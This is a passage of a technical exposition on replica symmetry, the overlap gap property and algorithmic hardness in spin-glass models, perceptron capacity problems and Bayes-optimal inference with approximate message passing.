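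A problem has the overlap gap property at a given energy if there are two numbers $\nu_1<\nu_2$ such that no two configurations with that energy or lower have an overlap between $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. This is a much stronger condition than a gap in the overlap distribution, which concerns only typical pairs under the Gibbs measure. Even a few exceptional pairs at intermediate overlaps would rule out the overlap gap property.

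The overlap gap property is an obstacle for any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes little when the disorder changes little. If we run such an algorithm on one draw of the disorder, then gradually replace the random numbers with new ones, rerunning it after each change, the overlap between the new output and the original one starts near 1. It is typically small by the end, when the disorder is independent of the original draw. Because the overlap changes in small steps, it must fall inside the gap at some point. The argument therefore needs the gap to exist also for pairs of solutions from two correlated draws, as *The maximum-average subtensor problem* (2025) explains.

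The first proof of this kind concerned large independent sets (sets of vertices with no edges between them) in sparse random graphs. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) reports that local algorithms find sets of half the maximum size. The original proof showed that they can't find sets larger than about 85% of the maximum, and later work lowered this limit to one half by considering more than two solutions at a time.

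*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) lists AMP, Langevin dynamics and low-degree polynomials among the methods that overlap gap arguments can rule out. It also mentions an exception, since Gaussian elimination solves systems of linear equations in polynomial time even when their solutions are widely separated. The overlap gap property therefore rules out particular classes of algorithms but doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm.

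For mixed $p$-spin models, the best algorithms and the limits nearly meet. Montanari's review gives a formula for the lowest energy that incremental message passing can reach, under a technical condition, and a theorem that no algorithm in a broad stable class does better. On the sphere, this energy per spin is

$$-\int_0^1\sqrt{\xi''(t)}\,dt .$$

The lowest energy that stable algorithms can reach in the pure 3-spin model is $-2\sqrt{2/3}\approx-1.633$, while the true minimum is about $-1.657$. This limit coincides with the threshold energy, where the marginal minima lie. The RS solution is unstable in both the SK model and the 3-spin model at zero temperature in a vanishing field, but stable algorithms can reach the minimum energy in the SK model and stop about 1.5% short of it in the 3-spin model.

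### Gardner's perceptron

The perceptron was one of the first learning problems to which physicists applied the replicon test. Elizabeth Gardner studied it in 1988, partly with Bernard Derrida. Take $n$ random inputs with random labels $y_i=\pm1$, and ask for a weight vector with $\|w\|^2=d$ such that

$$y_i\,x_i\cdot w\ge\kappa\qquad\text{for every example.}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the margin. The capacity is the largest sampling ratio $\alpha$ at which such a vector still exists.

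For a typical $w$, each $y_i\,x_i\cdot w$ is a standard Gaussian variable $Z$. An example with $Z<\kappa$ needs a correction of $\kappa-Z$. Gordon's inequality, which compared the empirical risk with a simpler problem earlier, shows that the total squared correction cannot exceed $d$. The replica-symmetric capacity is therefore

$$\alpha_{\rm RS}(\kappa)=\frac1{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\kappa-Z,0)^2\big]} .$$

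At zero margin the expectation is one half, and the capacity is 2. We can confirm this by counting the labelings a perceptron can fit, which are exactly half of the $2^n$ possible labelings when $n=2d$.

The AT quantity at this capacity is equally simple. An example that the fit has to push up to the margin cancels any small change in its prediction completely, so $c=1$, and the other examples have $c=0$. Hence

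$$A=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]=\frac{P(Z<\kappa)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\kappa-Z,0)^2\big]} .$$

This gives 0.44 at $\kappa=1$, exactly 1 at $\kappa=0$, and 1.47 at $\kappa=-0.5$. When solutions run out, the RS solution is still stable for positive margins, marginal at zero margin, and already unstable for negative margins.

For $\kappa\ge0$, the replica-symmetric solution is stable and optimisation is easy. The set of solutions is convex if we also allow shorter weight vectors, and algorithms find solutions up to capacity. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) notes that the capacity formula has been proved rigorously for all $\kappa\ge0$.

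Above capacity, one can still look for the weights that misclassify the fewest examples. As shown earlier, $A$ is infinite when the loss is the number of errors, so the RS solution is unstable. A convex loss with a ridge penalty keeps $A$ below 1 on the same data, so the instability comes from counting errors rather than from the perceptron or its data.

### Negative margins and committee machines

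With a negative margin, the perceptron may misclassify an example slightly. Each example now excludes a cap smaller than half the sphere, and the remaining region is not convex. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2025) computes the capacity of this model and of a tree committee machine, in which each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input and a fixed combination of the hidden units determines the label.

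They solve the equations with up to 100 steps of RSB. The equations are hard to solve right at capacity, so they calculate how fast the logarithm of the volume of solutions shrinks as the margin increases. This rate diverges at capacity, and its inverse falls to zero almost linearly, so they can extrapolate precisely to find the capacity. The results for very wide committee machines at zero margin are as follows.

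| Activation function | $A=1$ at $\alpha$ | RS capacity | One-step capacity | Full-RSB capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

The RS capacity is about 11% too high for ReLU and 2–3% too high for the other functions. One step of RSB removes nearly all of this error. But the instability at $\alpha\approx1.72$ is a poor guide to when solutions run out, since the ReLU network can fit random labels with over 50% more examples than that.

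For the negative-margin perceptron, an incremental message-passing algorithm provably finds solutions up to capacity if the overlap distribution of typical solutions has no gap. This no-gap condition holds throughout the full-RSB phase, where $A>1$. Annesi and colleagues locate the boundary of that phase by following $q(x)$, which describes the overlap distribution. At the boundary, the slope of $q(x)$ turns negative at one end, which is impossible for a valid $q(x)$ and is a sign that a gap is opening.

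The algorithm also solves some problems in the gapped phase, where the overlaps between typical solutions have a gap. If the gap at some $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ disappears when one adds examples or raises the margin, the algorithm can solve that harder problem, and its solution also solves the original one. Annesi and colleagues conclude that parts of the gapped phase should not have the overlap gap property.

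Gradient descent does less well. Annesi and colleagues ran it on the cross-entropy loss at a margin of $-0.5$, with $N=1000$, 2000 and 4000 weights and up to two million passes through the data. At this margin, the RS capacity is 4.77 and the full-RSB value is about 4.7. As $N$ grows, the drop in success rate from 1 to 0 becomes sharper, but it occurs at a value of $\alpha$ clearly below capacity. They found the same for a ReLU committee machine with 100 hidden units. The shortfall occurs whether or not typical solutions have a gap, so instability does not explain it. They suggest that gradient descent tends to find very unusual solutions and fails when it can no longer reach them.

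### The perceptron with binary weights

Restricting every weight to $\pm1$ almost reverses the situation. At zero margin, solutions exist up to $\alpha\approx0.833$, where the replica-symmetric entropy (the logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by the number of weights) reaches zero. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted this value in 1989. Ding and Sun proved that solutions exist below it, and Huang proved that none exist above it, but each proof depended on an unverified numerical condition. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both conditions with computer-checked interval arithmetic, which establishes the capacity as 0.8330786 to seven decimal places.

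The AT quantity $A$ combines the responses of weights and examples in the usual way. Solving the RS equations at capacity gives $q\approx0.564$ and $A\approx0.54$, and $A$ reaches 1 only at $\alpha\approx1.015$. Between capacity and this value of $\alpha$, the RS solution passes the replicon test but describes weights that fit all the examples, although no such weights exist. As in the pure $p$-spin models, a test for small changes in the overlap cannot detect the transition.

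(Shmalo also certifies what the paper calls an Almeida-Thouless contraction, with a bound of 0.96. This bounds the slope of the iteration for $q$, in which all replicas change together, so it is not a bound on $A$.)

Typical solutions are isolated at every positive $\alpha$: getting from one of them to any other solution requires flipping a number of weights proportional to the total number of weights. This isolation is compatible with replica symmetry, as are the shattered clusters of the $p$-spin models. But a search that changes a few weights at a time has almost no chance of hitting an isolated solution, which suggests that the problem should be hard even at very small $\alpha$.

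Some algorithms nevertheless find solutions at substantial $\alpha$. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) points out that they do not need to sample solutions uniformly. Besides the isolated solutions, there are rare regions where very many solutions lie close together. These regions contain an exponentially small share of all solutions, so they have a negligible effect on the entropy and $A$, but a search can approach such a region from many directions. Researchers measure this crowding by the local entropy, the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance.

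The training loss can steer a search towards these regions. Cross-entropy keeps falling as an example's margin grows, even after the perceptron has classified it correctly, so it favours solutions with large margins. Flipping a few weights in such a solution is less likely to cause errors, so it tends to have many other solutions nearby.

The dense regions seem to disappear before $\alpha$ reaches capacity. According to Annesi and colleagues, the problem is conjectured to have the overlap gap property above $\alpha\approx0.77$. If so, stable algorithms should fail between 0.77 and 0.833, even though solutions exist and $A$ is well below 1. In the negative-margin perceptron, by contrast, $A$ was above 1 and an algorithm provably reaches capacity. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) describes local entropy and the overlap gap property as the two main ideas about cases where solutions exist but algorithms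 fail to find them, and says that there is still no general explanation.

### Bayes-optimal inference

There is a large class of problems in which replica symmetry always holds. In Bayes-optimal inference, one knows the random process that generated the data and works with the posterior distribution of the unknown quantity. Montanari's review uses the example of a hidden vector $\theta$ with $N$ independent entries of mean square 1 and the data

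$$Y=\frac\lambda N\,\theta\theta^\top+W ,$$

where $W$ is symmetric Gaussian noise with variance $1/N$ per entry and $\lambda$ now denotes the strength of the signal.

Given $Y$, the true $\theta$ has the same distribution as a sample from the posterior. The overlap between a posterior sample and the true $\theta$ therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between two independent posterior samples. Such relations, which physicists call Nishimori identities, make the overlap concentrate on one value, apart from symmetries such as the sign of $\theta$ and exceptional values of $\lambda$.

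AMP is easy to analyse here. After $k$ steps, its knowledge of each entry of $\theta$ is equivalent to one observation with Gaussian noise and a signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma_k$, which follows the recursion

$$\gamma_{k+1}=\lambda^2F(\gamma_k).$$

$F(\gamma)$ is the mean square of the best estimate of an entry from such an observation. Starting from a small $\gamma$, AMP stops at the lowest stable fixed point of this recursion. The best possible estimate corresponds to the fixed point that the free energy selects, and AMP does not reach that point if it is higher than the one where AMP stops.

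This happens, for instance, if 99% of the entries of $\theta$ are zero and the rest are $\pm10$. For small $\gamma$, $F(\gamma)\approx\gamma$, so when $\lambda<1$ the AMP recursion returns to $\gamma=0$. The free energy is $\lambda^2/4$ at this uninformative fixed point and roughly the entropy of a single entry, about 0.063, at the informative one. The informative fixed point therefore has the lower free energy once $\lambda$ exceeds about $2\sqrt{0.063}\approx0.5$. For $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, an exhaustive search could recover most of $\theta$, but AMP does no better than guessing.

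In this model, $A$ is $\lambda^2$ times the mean squared posterior variance of an entry. At $\lambda=0.7$, $A$ is 0.49 at the uninformative fixed point and much smaller at the informative one, so both pass the replicon test. The test therefore does not detect the hard range. AMP cannot leave the uninformative fixed point because that point is stable.

According to Montanari, neither a fixed number of first-order steps, such as those of gradient descent, nor a polynomial of fixed degree in the data can outperform the best version of AMP on this problem. The claim that the same limit applies to every polynomial-time algorithm is still a conjecture.
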